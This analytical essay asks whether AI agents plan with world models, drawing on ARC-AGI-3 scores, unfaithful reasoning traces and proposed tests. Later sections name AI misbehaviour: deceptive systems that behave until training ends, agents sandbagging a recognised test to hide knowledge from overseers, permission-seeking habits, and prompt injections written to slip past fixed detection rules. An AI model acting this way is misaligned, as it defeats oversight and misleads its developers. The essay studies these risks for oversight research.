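*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a test of small computer games that agents must learn by playing. Each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a key, click on a cell or undo its last move, depending on the game. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people, and thinking between moves does not count. The designers required that a million random moves not beat any level after the introductory one.

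People could solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, while the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup in September and 99.9% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. It needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. Faisal (2026) also reports the 100% score in *ARC Prize 2026*.

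Liew (2026) found in *Explore Before You Solve* that all 25 public games were "reachable" by mindless strategies, ten of them in a single blind move. Random play still scored zero in Liew's tests, so these strategies may get past only the easy opening levels. The GPT-6 Astra scores come from a different, semi-private set of games.

To beat most people at unfamiliar games, an agent almost certainly has to learn what the controls do and use that knowledge. The scores are therefore good evidence that its policy contains information about each game's transition function, at least the parts that matter for winning. They are little evidence that it contains information about the rest, such as what a button does if the agent can win without it.

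The scores are weaker evidence about how the agent chooses its actions. It might have learned general habits for new games, such as trying every key once and then moving loose pieces towards matching gaps. Its notes suggest that it did more. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) includes a sample in which the model recorded the level, the direction of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models like these, but he says the key question is how robust the ability is, and nobody knows yet. Researchers could edit one of the recorded rules to test whether the notes guide the model's play.

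### Models outside the network

Notes like these are a world model that isn't in the network's weights. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. These are GPT-6 Astra's scores and total costs at four levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | Adapted setup | Cost |
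|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Extra reasoning helped the model a lot when it had to work from its notes, but hardly at all when it could keep its earlier thinking. Much of what it knew about a game must have been in the material it carried from move to move. Someone who tested it only on the standard setup would have badly underestimated its abilities. The comparison also raises a problem for oversight, because the setup with the better results relies on reasoning outsiders can't read.

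Written reasoning doesn't reliably show how an agent reached its answer either. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints in test questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. An agent can also record something and then fail to use it. Upreti and colleagues note that current agents sometimes paraphrase a tool's output until it agrees with what they already believed, instead of changing the belief. They recommend moving an agent's knowledge into explicit structures that people and programs can check, such as a formal list of what each tool requires and does.

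An agent can also rely on tools for prediction. A coding agent can compare changes by trying them in a test copy of a program, even if it can't predict the results itself. Carlsmith describes a company that uses one system to propose plans, another to forecast earnings and a third to judge whether a plan is legal. The three systems plan together, although none of them does so alone. A forecast about an agent therefore has to specify which notes, tools and other systems count as part of the agent.

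### Whether current agents meet the conditions for simple rules

Simple rules do best when data are scarce, goals are narrow, feedback is quick and mistakes are easy to undo. Current agents have few observations of a new game or a new company's software, but their earlier training can serve as a prior, as TabPFN's does. Their goals are broad, since the same model may write a program, book a trip and play an unfamiliar game. It also accepts new goals in words, as the agents in the theorems do. But those theorems assume that the agent succeeds at goals about a single environment, and nobody has shown that a deployed agent meets that premise.

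Horizon is harder to judge. The research group METR estimates the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that an agent completes half the time. In early 2025 this was about an hour for the best model, and it has grown many times over since. But this length doesn't measure goal depth, since a day's programming might consist of a hundred short rounds of editing and testing. METR's success rate is also an average over tasks, while Theorem 1 requires a limit on regret for each goal, so it guarantees nothing about an agent that always fails at some of its goals.

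Familiarity with a test's tasks can also raise agents' scores. Upreti and colleagues report that leading agents scored at least 15 points lower on SWE-bench Pro, a software repair test with withheld tasks and a standardized agent setup, than on an earlier version.

Programming suits agents that work by feedback, because a failed test shows up within seconds and a programmer can restore yesterday's code. An agent can't undo some other actions, such as sending an email or deleting a backup. Carlsmith expects planning to be most useful in complex, unfamiliar environments that allow little trial and error, so success at negotiating a contract would be better evidence of planning than success at fixing code. ARC-AGI-3 is stricter than programming in that every exploratory move lowers the score, but some of its games let the agent undo a move.

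Agents also encounter web pages that change without notice and pages with hidden instructions meant to hijack any agent that reads them. An attacker who learns a fixed rule for spotting such instructions can write ones that evade it. Tests of how agents cope with change may be less novel to the agents than they look. For example, while solving a puzzle from an earlier ARC test, Gemini 3 used that test's number code for colours, which wasn't in the prompt.

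In the ARC-AGI-3 results, the highest reasoning effort was the cheapest on both setups, because it led to fewer moves and so to fewer calls to the model. The time and money spent on thinking may still favour rules for a task that an agent repeats thousands of times a day, where it could work out a good routine once and then stop planning.

### What each view predicts

Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by intervening, even when the agents' scores are equal.

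| Test | Learned rules | A planning model | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change what an action does | Makes the old choice until it has practised | Changes its choice once it registers the change | Adapts quickly only where it was already planning |
| Set a new goal in a familiar environment | Performs little better than a beginner | Performs near its usual standard | Performs well, but thinks for longer |
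| Ask about one fact in several ways | Gives conflicting answers | Gives answers that agree | Agrees more when it has time to think |
| Remove the activity or note that tracks a feature | Goes wrong only where a rule uses that feature | Goes wrong in every plan that depends on it | Goes wrong mainly in unfamiliar situations |

The argument of Richens and colleagues leads to a different kind of prediction, that as agents get better at longer and more varied goals, the transition probabilities observers recover from their choices should become more accurate, whichever column describes the agent. If accuracy doesn't improve, that wouldn't refute the theorem, but it could show that real agents are too far from its premise for it to matter.

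None of these tests is decisive alone. Upreti and colleagues suggest planting different kinds of error in the output of an agent's tools. They classify an agent as model-free if it repeats the failed call, and as model-based if it recognizes the type of error and changes its strategy. But a model-free agent could pass by learning a separate rule for each common error, so testers would need errors that training is unlikely to have covered. Removing a represented state may also fail as a test, because an agent like Flint's has no single record of its beliefs to remove.

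### How the risks differ

A computer programmed to attack a known flaw in other machines can do great damage without a planning model, but the attack stops working once people fix the flaw. An agent that plans could look for another. Carlsmith draws a similar contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up.

Planning also makes some kinds of deception possible. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that behaves as its developers want until training ends, while keeping a different objective. To do this, the system would need to know how training affects it and when training has ended. Winning unfamiliar games doesn't show that an agent knows either of these things.

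Agents that run on rules may still be unsafe. If asking for wider permissions often helped an agent finish its training tasks, it might learn to ask for them everywhere, even without a model of how power helps achieve goals. *Convergence Towards World-Models* argues that useful rules often run on top of a world model, because a rule can do more when it responds to "my opponent is preparing an attack" than to raw pixels. It also suggests that a rule aimed at a rough substitute for the real goal can become entrenched, because it earns most of the reward before training finds anything better. An agent with such a rule could then competently pursue the wrong goal in many settings. Copies of the same agent would also tend to fail in the same situations.

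An agent that plans may foresee an accident that no rule covers. Whether it avoids the accident depends on its objective and on how accurate its world model is.

Some writers doubt that people plan much, even though people are the usual example of intelligence that plans. On this view, people reach distant goals largely through habits they learn from others, and cultures keep the habits that work. A student may apply to university, for example, mainly because classmates do. This would explain how people manage when the results of a choice arrive too late for them to learn much by trial and reward. An AI system trained on human writing could pick up the same habits, and its apparent planning might then be a set of separate routines rather than a general ability to plan for any goal.

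Carlsmith replies that all complex thought consists of simpler steps, so finding heuristics inside a person or a machine doesn't settle whether the whole works like planning. His argument depends only on whether the behaviour is flexible enough to be predicted correctly by treating it as planning. Inherited habits also can't fully explain achievements with no precedent, such as the first moon landing, for which engineers had to calculate a route nobody had flown. The habit view could still be right about most of what people do, and about many AI agents. A fair test would give an agent a distant goal for which human writing contains no instructions.

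### Extracting a model for oversight

If capable agents contain accurate world models, people might be able to use those models to supervise the agents. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) argues that reading an agent's world model would be enough to make the agent safe, even if its goals and plans stayed hidden. Developers could define goals in terms of the agent's own concepts, or keep only the world model and train a new policy on it. According to the post, advanced agents will probably store their knowledge in a consistent format, because many parts of the agent have to use it.

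The post also cites evidence that language models of the time didn't do this. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being there but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. An overseer who read only one of those two records could be wrong about what the model would do.

Overseers can recover a world model from an agent's choices without decoding its internals, but the number of questions they need to ask grows with the square of the number of states. An ARC-AGI-3 grid has about 10⁴⁹³² possible states, so nobody could ask about every transition. Overseers would have to ask about a few broad events, such as whether a command deletes customer records, and they could miss events they didn't think to ask about.

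Nayebi gives some reason to hope that work on one agent would carry over to others. He proves that if two agents' regret approaches zero on the same tasks and neither stores more than it needs, they must draw the same distinctions between situations, though they may encode those distinctions differently. Large networks probably store much more than any one set of tasks requires, so the result may not apply to them directly.

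The recovery procedure also assumes that the agent is pursuing the goals its testers set. An agent that recognized the test could deliberately choose badly, and its overseers would wrongly conclude that it lacked the knowledge it was hiding. The method is therefore least reliable for the deceptive systems that Hubinger and colleagues fear most.

With a cooperative agent, overseers could use the recovered model to check a proposed plan. If the agent described the plan as harmless but the recovered model gave a high chance that it would delete customer records, the overseers would have good reason to block the plan. The model wouldn't show which plan the agent would choose next, because a transition function contains no goals. For the same reason, anyone who obtained a copy could use it to plan for their own goals.
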